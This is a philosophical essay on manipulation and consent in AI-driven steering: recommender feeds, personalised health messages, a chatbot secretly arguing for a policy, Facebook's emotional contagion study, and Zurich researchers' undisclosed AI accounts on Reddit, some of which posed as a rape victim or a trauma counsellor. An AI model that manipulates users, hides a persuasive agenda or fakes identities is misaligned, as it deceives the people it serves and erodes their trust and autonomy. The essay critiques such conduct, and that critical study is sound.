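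Pressure is difficult to fit into this theory. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has cooked. She may be right to believe him, and her alarm fits the situation, so he hasn't put her into a faulty state of mind. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory to deal with such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on his "Mistake Account" a manipulator induces a mistake, which can be either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. This fits a parent who gives in and buys her son a phone she thinks he shouldn't have. It fits the wife less well, because she may correctly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than the risk of him hurting himself.

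Other philosophers look at how the person being influenced responds to reasons. The crudest version of this idea, that all non-rational influence is manipulation, is far too broad. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new and work entirely through disgust, yet few people would call it manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview is also a non-rational influence, since a good suit is poor evidence of what someone is like at work.

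Jason Hanna therefore adds that the non-rational influence must make the person's deliberation worse. The lung photograph arguably makes it better, if the smoker had been ignoring a risk she knew about. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it leaves the target's reasoning intact. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks the manipulator relies on her ability to reason rather than bypassing it, because his plan depends on her own deliberation.

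Each of these accounts needs a standard for which reasons count. Klenk imagines that Kelly wants Bart to vote for a candidate whom the evidence supports, while Bart trusts only sources that favour the opponent. Kelly wins his vote by appealing to his enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of her candidate's party. Bart now votes as he should given the facts, but not as he should given what he could have known. Klenk offers the case as a difficulty for the trickery view and is unsure whether Kelly manipulated Bart. Renzo could reply that donkeys are the wrong reason by either standard. Still, a steerer that is sure of its facts, as a health service may be, will be tempted to count any influence towards the right answer as an improvement in people's reasoning.

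Klenk proposes that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows people any reasons. An honest persuader would drop an argument after learning that it worked only by confusing people, whereas a manipulator would keep using it. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

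The best support for this proposal is the case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about the environment and only wants their votes. The voters reason well and reach a true conclusion, so there is no fault under the trickery view. Klenk thinks the fault is that she used good arguments only because they were effective. The proposal also covers people who manipulate without planning to, such as someone who sulks until he gets his way.

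This account has two weaknesses. First, it counts a lot of innocent behaviour as manipulation. The job applicant chose his suit because suits work, and parents often get a toddler into a coat without explaining why. Klenk accepts that much manipulation is permissible, but then calling something manipulation no longer implies that it is wrong. Second, Klenk states the account inconsistently. It has two conditions for influence that isn't negligent: the influencer would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed reasons, and the method does reveal reasons. At one point Klenk counts someone as a manipulator for failing either condition, so a conscientious teacher whose explanation confuses the class would be manipulating it. At another point Klenk counts only someone who fails both, which excludes the politician because her arguments are good. The first condition alone works better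 than either combination.

Since no definition covers every case, some philosophers doubt that one is needed. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is a problem. This approach makes sense for AI systems because the features these philosophers describe can occur separately.

### Predicting a response and exploiting it

Steerers predict how people will respond, and so do good teachers. A teacher may know that one pupil will understand fractions if she talks about pizza and another if she talks about money. She chooses each explanation for its predicted effect, has a goal for both pupils, and probably doesn't tell them why they heard different things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about software that picks the order of maths exercises. Such software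 has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. The paper therefore rejects the proposal to count all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation.

To exploit a pupil, the teacher must do more than predict. For Susser and colleagues, she would have to use a weakness covertly, perhaps by offering an expensive summer course just when the pupil feels stupid. Alan Strudler, whose account is similar, proposes a useful test: whether the method works only because the target doesn't know how it works. The pizza explanation passes, because it would still help a pupil who knew why she was getting it. On Noggle's trickery view, the teacher would have to try to put the pupil in a state that the teacher herself considers faulty, such as an exaggerated fear of failing. Hanna and Renzo would ask whether the teacher had damaged the pupil's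 ability to weigh her reasons.

An influence can meet Klenk's condition without any bad aim behind it. Suppose a rhyme telling pupils to flip the second fraction and multiply raises test marks more than any explanation does. A teacher who wants her pupils to understand would use the rhyme sparingly. A teacher who cared only about marks would give up explaining, and so would a tutoring program whose only objective was marks, although nobody had decided that pupils shouldn't understand. If good explanations happened to earn the best marks, the program would behave just like the conscientious teacher. An inspector who read only the program's lessons could therefore miss the problem, and would need to find out what the program does when the method that earns the best marks isn't the one that best helps pupils understand.

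The ride-hailing company Uber has used both kinds of message on drivers who tried to log off. One told them that demand was very high in their area, which is a reason to keep driving if it is accurate. Another told them that they were, say, $10 away from making $330. That may also have been accurate, but $330 is an arbitrary figure, and Susser and colleagues see the message as an attempt to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. It shows how a true statement can be used to exploit someone, but it is a poor example of hidden influence because the driver can read the message and may well recognise the tactic.

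### Systems without intentions

Most of these definitions require intent, which makes them hard to apply when software finds the method itself. A system that tests notifications and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention may settle on a message that its designers never imagined, but that anyone would call manipulative if a person had written it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that the software doesn't manipulate anybody. One could also say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame the manipulation on a designer who took too little care to prevent it.

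Carroll and colleagues separate four things that a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. One can often read an incentive off a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. Take a feed that shows a user one post after another. Let a₁ be the first post, s₂ the user's state of mind when the second post arrives, and r₂ the reward the system gets from her response to the second post. The first post affects her state, and her state affects how she responds next, so the diagram contains the path

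a₁ → s₂ → r₂.

If engineers train the system to maximise the sum of its rewards, this path runs from its action through the user's mind to the system's goal. The system therefore has an incentive to change her state to make later rewards easier to get. If engineers instead train it only on the reward from the current post, r₂ is no longer part of the goal and that incentive disappears. The system can still gain reward by showing posts that provoke an immediate click, such as clickbait.

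Designers can use such a diagram to remove an incentive, for instance by penalising the system for influencing people. They can also try to hide the incentive by training the system on a deliberately false model in which posts don't affect the user's state. Neither method is foolproof, because someone must first draw the diagram, and it isn't obvious how to divide a mind into separate beliefs and preferences. Even if a system is trained only for short-term results, a company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts it, and keeps the most profitable versions, may be selecting for long-term influence that it never trained any version to pursue.

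A system can have an incentive to manipulate people without intending to, because it may have had too little data or training to discover what would be rewarded. An untrained system could also do something manipulative by chance. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about consciousness. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, but one possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If engineers stopped a feed from showing angry posts, and it began to hold the same users' attention with cliffhangers, that would be some evidence of intent in this sense.

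The other two axes, covertness and harm, are no easier to measure. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable because people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. Even designers don't fully understand what their systems do. Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For a feed, the alternative could be a random order, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each comparison can give a different answer.

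Carroll and colleagues lean towards making covertness a requirement for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't assent has been coerced. Nagging is also a counterexample to this argument, because parents whose child nags them into buying ice cream know what he is doing and don't assent to it, but he hasn't coerced them.

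In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk proposes asking whether an influence is accidental instead of whether anyone intended it, which avoids the question of machine intent. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching because its function is to maximise engagement, so its influence on them is not accidental. One can say that it "wants" them to stay, but only as a metaphor for what it optimises. Honest persuasion is also non-accidental, so one still needs a further test, such as Klenk's own, to identify manipulation.

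The absence of machine intentions matters less than it first appears when we judge those who steer, because the company that runs a feed has aims even if the feed may have none. Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator needn't intend to mislead anyone, and need only want a result and be reckless about how to get it. That description fits rather well a company that tells a system to increase viewing time by whatever works and doesn't check which methods it finds.

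### Reasoning well under a nudge

*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer 2023) argues that a nudge is a feature of a situation that enables someone to use a rule of thumb she is already disposed to use. For example, a shopper might take the first snack that is good enough, or an employee might leave a default alone because she doesn't know enough to choose. Parmer disagrees with the many critics who assume that nudges work by stopping people from thinking properly.

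These can be good rules. Nobody can weigh every item in a supermarket, and it makes sense to accept a default that an expert has set. Counting the points for and against an option can even predict its quality better than a standard statistical model, when there are many relevant points and they tend to go together. Good reasoning also requires flexibility, which a rule of thumb can allow. The shopper may set the rule aside if she decides that there are probably much better snacks further in, or if she suspects that the shop has arranged the shelves for its own benefit, in which case coming first is no reason to pick something.

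Parmer derives three requirements for a responsible nudge. It should rely on a rule that suits the situation, the person should draw on her own view of her reasons when she applies the rule, and she should be able to stop if she sees reasons to do something else. The order of names on a ballot is a nudge that can fail to meet them. Candidates at the top tend to gain votes, and if that is because people pick the first name, they are following a rule that most of them would reject if they thought about it. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether people stop following a nudge when they see reasons against it. Personalised steering makes the third requirement harder to meet, because a patient who doesn't know that a system chose the wording for her won't think to discount it.

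A nudge that meets all three requirements can still be manipulative. Parmer's example is a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks at the entrance and better but less profitable ones, at about the same price, by the till. Customers pick up the first snack that is good enough and see no need to look further, although they could. They reason well, and they still buy what the grocer wants them to buy. Parmer finds this especially pernicious because it works better the more fully customers endorse their choices, since contented people have no motive to reconsider.

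With a predictive model, the grocer could do this to each customer separately. Suppose an online shop can tell that a customer will accept any snack she would rate at least six out of ten. It can first show her the most profitable snack she would rate a six, and she will never reach the one she would rate a nine, which costs the same. A customer who accepts nothing below an eight would see the most profitable snack he would rate an eight. Both customers reason as well as Parmer asks, so a customer's good reasoning doesn't establish that the shop has treated her properly.

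It is less clear that the grocer has reduced anyone's autonomy. Parmer thinks the grocer leaves his customers' ability to guide themselves intact but undermines their autonomy in some other respect, though Parmer doesn't settle which. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues more radically that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, so only empirical tests could show that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Sarah Buss argues similarly that a manipulator normally leaves the choice to his victim. Those who think manipulation undermines autonomy can answer that a person with false beliefs about how to reach her goals is less able to govern her life, even if every choice is hers. That answer works for deception, but it doesn't obviously work for the grocer, whose customers believe nothing false about the snacks. The real complaint against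 him may be that he has used his customers.

### Manipulation for someone's own good

Few philosophers accept that manipulation is unobjectionable when it helps, which would follow if it were wrong only because of the harm it did. Susser and colleagues argue that even helpful manipulation does some harm, because it makes a person opaque to himself. They imagine someone who finds one day that a bad habit he has struggled with all his life is gone. He would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm, but expect such cases to be rare.

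In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have acted rightly on balance, but it also seems that an open method would have been better if one had been available. This is puzzling if manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy, because the friend supported the woman's own decision. One explanation is that he reduced her autonomy briefly but increased it overall. Renzo's explanation is that the friend treated her happiness as his goal but didn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

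Others think manipulation is less wrong, so there is less to outweigh. Baron holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that it doesn't apply at all in some settings. For example, a playwright who manipulates the audience's emotions does nothing wrong, and neither does a footballer who feints. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it eases everyday awkwardness. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, and that a manipulator does wrong only by infringing some other right.

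None of this yields a number, but on the view that manipulation always counts against an act, it should be weighed against only the good it adds to what the best open method would have achieved. In the invented vaccination example, the personalised texts produced 380 extra vaccinations. If the hidden personalisation is the manipulative part, the open alternative is to send everyone the best single text, which produces 320, so the manipulation adds 60. If the "reserved for you" wording is itself manipulative, the alternative is the plain reminder, which produces 180, so the manipulation adds 200. A steerer that cites all 380 to defend its methods is including vaccinations it could have achieved openly.

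The wrong of manipulation is harder to assess than its benefits. A single mildly manipulative text about a flu shot does very little to anyone, and most recipients would have behaved the same way without it. Susser and colleagues worry more about manipulation becoming a regular part of daily life. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, raises the related concern that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may become worse at judging for themselves, even when the systems are used for good ends. If that is right, the harm of well-meant manipulation grows with the number of parties steering people, though each can truthfully say its own share is tiny.

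### The three cases

The flu-shot message is at worst a mild case of manipulation. The texts are true, the dose exists, and a patient who books has a good reason to. But part of the influence is hidden, because patients can't easily discover that a prediction about them determined the wording. Whether the message also exploits a weakness depends on whether "reserved for you" usefully tells a patient that she won't have a wasted journey or merely makes the dose feel like hers, and we can't tell which from the bookings. By Klenk's standard, it also matters whether the doctors who approved the texts checked that each one gives patients a reason to book, or only that it was true. The service could easily fix most of this by rejecting texts that work only as pressure and by telling patients that it tests different wordings and picks one for each of them.

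The feed is clearly manipulative on Klenk's account, because it ranks posts by predicted engagement and would rank them the same way whether they informed people or enraged them. The trickery and reasons accounts would condemn only particular posts, such as a headline that creates a false expectation or a quarrel that provokes more anger than it deserves. They would not condemn a photograph of a friend's new baby, which may top the feed on a given morning but doesn't trick anybody or interfere with anyone's reasoning. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait manually. This is some evidence that their systems had learned to favour such posts, although users' tastes and the people who write the posts may also be responsible. It seems fairest to call the company reckless, and to call manipulative only those posts it lets through that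 trick people or interfere with their reasoning.

The chatbot that secretly argues for a policy is the most objectionable case, even if all its arguments are sound. The company has concealed the most important reason users have for deciding how far to trust the chatbot, so it is not enough to reply that users who hear good arguments are responding to reasons, which is the opposite of manipulation. A user who knew that the company had picked the side beforehand could ask what the chatbot had left out, or ignore the subject and get on with her budget. Because she takes the chatbot for an impartial assistant, she holds a false belief that the company has deliberately left in place, so the company also manipulates her on the trickery view. A company that allowed only sound arguments might not be negligent in Klenk's sense, and in that case the hidden-influence account explains better what is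 wrong. The company could remove most of the objection by adding a line in the chat saying that it has told the chatbot to favour the policy. If it leaves the line out because it expects to persuade fewer people with it, then by its own estimate the method depends on users not knowing.

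## Steering justified by consent

Suppose the company did add that line, and users who had read it kept discussing basic income with the chatbot. The arguments and the company's aim would be the same, but the users would have accepted the arrangement. People also install apps because they want to be pushed. A woman who wants to run three times a week downloads an app that learns when she is likely to skip a run and finds that she responds to news of her sister's marathon training, so it sends her that news when she is likely to skip. The app plays on her rivalry with her sister, but it doesn't wrong her, because she asked for this. If a stranger sent her the same messages, she could reasonably call it harassment.

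On the consent view, agreement of this kind makes steering legitimate whether or not the runner benefits. If she gets shin splints and regrets taking up running, the steering was still legitimate. She can also withdraw her consent at any time. Sending her more messages after she told the app to stop would wrong her, even if the messages still got her out of the house.

### Explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent

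The runner gave explicit consent, because she said yes to something she understood. A person gives tacit consent by acting in a way she knows will count as agreeing. For example, people at a meeting tacitly consent to finish early if the chair proposes it and nobody objects. Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if asked. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious patient.

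Companies that run feeds rely heavily on tacit consent. Users know that an algorithm orders the posts they see, and they keep scrolling, so they presumably accept some ordering. But people can't tacitly consent to what they don't know about, and staying means little when leaving is hard. David Hume made the second point in 1748 against the claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Leaving a social network is less drastic, but someone whose customers or old friends are all on it may not think of staying as a choice.

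Hypothetical consent is weaker still. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. That a patient would have agreed to a text message suggests the message is reasonable, but it doesn't mean she gave anyone permission to send it. A surgeon can't ask an unconscious patient for consent, but a feed or a chatbot can usually ask its users, since it already has their attention and a screen to show the question on.

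Surveys are the obvious way to find out what people would agree to. For *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein asked representative samples in six countries about 15 nudges. They found strong majority support for the kinds that democratic governments had adopted or were seriously considering, though support was noticeably lower in Hungary and Denmark. Subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating were much less popular. Such results give a government some reason to think that calorie labels won't offend most people, but they don't show that any particular person consents. If 80% of patients approved of personalised reminders, a service that texted a million patients would still text 200,000 who hadn't approved.

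People may also approve of the goal without thinking much about the technique. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (2017), David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers found that Americans judged the same kind of nudge more favourably when the example served a policy or a politician they liked. Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in Germany, Britain and the United States about personalisation online. Respondents accepted personalised services more readily than the data collection those services depend on, and tended to object to personalised political advertising. So a survey that covers only outcomes will overstate what people would agree to.

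One might instead ask what people would accept after thinking it over. DeliberationBench, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, proposes a similar test. It compares a chatbot's influence on opinions with how opinions changed in Deliberative Polls, where citizens study and discuss a question together. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading language models. The comparison could expose a chatbot that pulls people away from where discussion would take them. But it looks only at the opinions people end up with, so it may miss a chatbot that leads someone to the same opinion through a trick she would never have agreed to.

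According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves it and may even require it. That seems true of courtship, but the same person might not accept manipulation from an advertiser. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship explains why the two cases can differ.

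### Agreeing to a goal and agreeing to a method

People can agree to a goal without agreeing to every method of reaching it. The running app could tell its user that a friend is waiting for her in the park when nobody is. This might well get her outside, which is the goal she agreed to, but she didn't agree to be lied to. Similarly, a patient who asks a doctor to treat his back pain hasn't agreed to surgery. People can also agree to a method without agreeing to the goal. A driver may turn on route suggestions in a navigation app, and the company may then use them to send him past shops that pay for the traffic.

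Yeung puts this distinction in legal terms. She argues that people have a right not to be deceived, separate from their right to control their data, so deception needs its own consent. Accepting a privacy policy doesn't give that consent, even if it permits the data processing. A person can agree to a type of deception without knowing the details, as patients do when they join a drug trial in which some of them will get a placebo.

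A notice must be specific to support a claim of consent. Yeung imagines Facebook using its feed to influence an election. A notice that the algorithm serves the company's commercial success would not be enough, because it would not disclose the deception. A notice that the algorithm encourages users to favour Facebook's preferred candidates would come much closer to being enough, since users who dislike that could leave. Yeung still doubts that it would work in practice, because hardly anyone would read it.

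### Asking people how they want to change

Steering is harder to justify by consent when it changes what people want as well as what they do. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a recommender (software that picks what to show each user) can't respect people simply by leaving their preferences alone, because people welcome some changes. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gradually changed his taste would benefit him.

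His wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or about how others may change them. Guilty pleasures are a familiar example, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin add that people care about how their preferences change as well as the result. The mushroom-hater might be happy to start liking mushrooms because of good recipes, but furious to learn that the app had been hiding everything else.

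One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask her, before showing it, whether she is comfortable with that change. The precedent is film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch. A recommender could also show a user the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred that she loves 1970s musicals, she could reply that she had watched one with her mother and didn't want any more.

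Telling users what the system has inferred would be easy. The main proposal is more difficult to carry out because it requires predicting how a video will change someone's tastes over a year, which is far harder than predicting whether they'll click on it. Users would also find it unbearable to be asked about every item. It seems more practical to ask them occasionally about broad changes, such as whether they want help getting into classical music or would like to see less about dieting.

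### What clicking "agree" leaves out

Most people consent online by clicking a button below a document they haven't read. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy would take a person 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks. Shorter notices don't solve the problem, because a notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, and adding them overwhelms people. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the transparency paradox. Companies that collect data in the hope of finding uses for it later can't describe those uses in advance.

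An operator that wants real consent can limit what its system may do, so that there is less to describe to people. Lauffenburger and colleagues' program chose only from a list of messages that people had written beforehand, so a patient could have looked through a sample and agreed to receive any message on the list. A chatbot that composes new arguments for each user has no such list, so its operator would have to describe the chatbot's limits instead, such as a promise that it will never invent facts or pose as a human.

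Those who steer people can also manipulate them into consenting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, though they disagree about which influences count as manipulation. A company can test twenty versions of its consent screen and keep the one that gets the most people to press "agree". The percentage who agree then depends on the screen as much as on the users. Some consent therefore has to come from a question that nobody has tuned to win agreement, with equally prominent buttons and nothing ticked in advance.

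Even honest consent can lose its value if the system changes the person who gives it. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could work on users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with apparent permission. The change could also be gradual. Suppose the running app asks for renewed consent every month, each time proposing slightly more intrusive messages. By December the runner accepts messages she would have refused in January, having approved every step. The app could show her what she wrote in January and ask whether she still means it, so that she would notice the change. That wouldn't settle whether her earlier or later view is right, since people do change their minds for good reasons.

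One person's consent can also affect people who never agreed to anything. Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*, point out that a user who opens her profile to a company can expose her friends' data as well. They propose "distributed consent", in which people make their own agreement conditional on that of their contacts, and find in simulations that even low adoption would let large parts of a network stay both connected and private. This protects people from disclosure by their friends, but not from the use of strangers' responses, which are enough to build an uplift model. A patient who refuses to share her record of past responses can still receive the message that worked on other women of her age.

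Yeung concludes that individual notice and consent can't settle whether hypernudging is legitimate. Her deeper reason is that relying on consent means treating each user as a consumer making a private bargain, whereas these systems shape what people become and how well they can govern themselves together. She compares users' consent to that of a compulsive gambler. That comparison is too strong for most users, who can close the app, but her point about the limits of private bargains doesn't depend on it. If everyone in a town freely accepted a feed that made local news disappear, each resident might get a fair deal as a customer and still lose something as a citizen. Fixing that would take some form of collective authorisation.

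### The publicity test

Thaler and Sunstein demand that nudgers be willing to defend their nudges publicly, a check that doesn't require asking everyone for consent. They adapt it from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it the publicity principle. Applied to steering, it rules out methods that a steerer could not defend openly to the people it steers. For example, if a health service would be embarrassed to explain why it sends one patient a message meant to cause guilt and another a message meant to reassure, it should probably stop doing so.

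The test is useful because it applies before anything goes wrong, and to methods as well as goals. But being willing to defend a method is different from having disclosed it. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door saying that the healthier dishes are more prominent because many customers find them hard to choose. That sign lets people object or eat elsewhere, which a speech prepared in case of complaints does not. The philosopher Luc Bovens, who remarked that such techniques "work best in the dark", also distinguished between announcing a type of influence and making each instance detectable. A company that announces that it personalises messages has done the former, but a user looking at a message still can't tell how the company chose it for her. (Experiments often find that disclosure weakens a nudge less than Bovens's remark suggests.)

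The steerer also judges whether its own methods pass the test. Someone who sincerely believes in the cause can imagine a successful defence of almost anything, and a shameless company will defend methods that a decent one would hide. Public opinion is no guarantee either, since a majority may approve of manipulating a minority it dislikes. The test works best as a veto, because failing it is good evidence against a method, but passing it shows little until the people affected have heard the defence.

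### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In one week of January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread through a social network (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the software withheld a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find a missing post by visiting the friend's page.

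People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. Withholding negative posts had the opposite effect. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest difference amounts to one missing positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argue that on a service of Facebook's size, such small effects add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. It is less certain that anyone's mood changed, because "not happy" counts as positive in a word count, and people whose friends seem gloomy may keep good news to themselves out of tact.

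Nobody told the participants about the experiment before or during the week it ran. The paper said that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to this policy when they joined. Kashmir Hill later reported in *Forbes* that Facebook had added "research" to the uses listed in the policy only in May 2012, four months after the January experiment.

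Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that its review board for research on people didn't need to approve the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After the public outcry, the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a note by its editor-in-chief, Verma. He accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research, which normally call for informed consent and a chance to opt out. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected those principles. The journal did not retract the paper. Facebook first defended the experiment as a way to improve its service, then admitted it had handled the study badly and, as Yeung recounts, promised an "enhanced review process" for such research.

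The legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended experiments like this one. She argued that people object when a company compares two versions of a service, even though they would have accepted either version if the company had imposed it on everyone without a test. She has a point, because Facebook's ordinary ranking also hides most of what a user's friends post. But on the consent view, if an unread policy can't authorise one week of altered feeds, it can't authorise the ranking during the rest of the year either. The experiment was still worse in one respect, because users who know about ranking expect it to pick posts that will interest them, and here Facebook hid posts to see how that would affect their emotions.

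Facebook and the researchers were also willing to defend the study in public, since they published it in a leading journal. They thought it passed the publicity test, but it failed once users heard about the experiment.

### The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes her mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded her. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to compete for deltas without telling anyone on the forum.

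Their anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. In one, language models received only the post. In another, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, used a model to compare them in a knockout tournament, and published the winner after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

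The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. After discarding posts that were later deleted, the researchers analysed 478.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments did far better than the average human reply, even allowing for deltas awarded partly out of courtesy. Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the method, made no clear difference. However, more than half the posts dropped out of the analysis, and if people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high.

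Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. The model identified first-person claims to an identity or experience in 43% of them. No such claim can be true of a language model, and the researchers who ran the experiment say they reviewed every comment before it was posted.

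The posters had asked for arguments against their views, and the researchers relied on this when they called the setting ethical. But the posters had consented only to the goal of having their views challenged. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so members who posted there had, if anything, tacitly refused the method. The instructions to the profiling model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

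The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but maintained that the subject's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier, called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding. When the moderators complained, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal.

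That position lasted only days. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish and later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, which seems inconsistent with its warning to that researcher. It also promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments on them.

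Disclosure would have changed the results, but there were other ways to study the question. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments on a more alarming subject. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, consented after a warning that what they read might be inaccurate, and got a correction afterwards if the AI had argued for a conspiracy. People who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, so the Zurich study could have shown something that these experiments could not. The researchers could still have asked the moderators, and the likelihood of a refusal was not a good reason to avoid asking.

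Jaidka and Ahmed argue that research ethics built around individual consent also overlooks harm to the community. Someone who never interacted with the accounts may now wonder whether the rape survivor she is arguing with is real, and the posters could not have consented to that on her behalf.

### The three cases

Patients who give a health service their phone numbers expect reminders, so they have at least tacitly agreed to the flu-shot message and its goal, but not to the service using predictions about them to choose the wording. Most would probably not mind, but the service can easily ask when they register, and send the plain reminder to anyone who prefers it. In the invented example, if a tenth of the patients in each group chose the plain reminder, the service would lose 20 of its 380 extra vaccinations. That loss is small enough to accept, because the service could then say that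 the other patients had agreed.

Users of the feed have accepted ranking, but few of them would say they share the company's goal of keeping them on the service for as long as possible. The company could earn their consent by stating that goal plainly, offering other rankings that are just as easy to select, and asking again from time to time. A user who then chose the most engrossing feed would have no complaint on her own behalf, even if she slept less as a result.

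Users haven't consented to the chatbot secretly arguing for a policy. They agreed to get help with a budget, and they can't tacitly accept an instruction to persuade them that they don't know about. A clear notice in the chat would change that, but a sentence deep in the terms of service wouldn't. Even if a million users read the notice and agreed to be persuaded, the policy they vote for would also bind people who have never used the chatbot.

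## Steering as unaccountable power

A voter who has never used the chatbot can still object that a company she has no say over has the power to help decide the law. She can't complain that the company tricked her or ignored her refusal, because she has had no dealings with it. On the political view of steering, her objection is the most serious one, and it would still apply if every user had consented and every argument the chatbot made were sound.

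### Wrongs to individuals and faults in a structure

Benn and Lazar distinguish interactional from structural criticisms of a social practice. An interactional criticism concerns dealings between particular people and whether any of them has violated another's claim. Such a claim holds whether or not others support it, as a slave's claim to freedom did where most people accepted slavery. A structural criticism concerns the combined results of all the dealings, including who ends up with power, knowledge and money. No individual has a right to a particular distribution of these, so people have to decide on it together. A structural cause therefore gets part of its value from winning others over, as a movement for national self-determination does.

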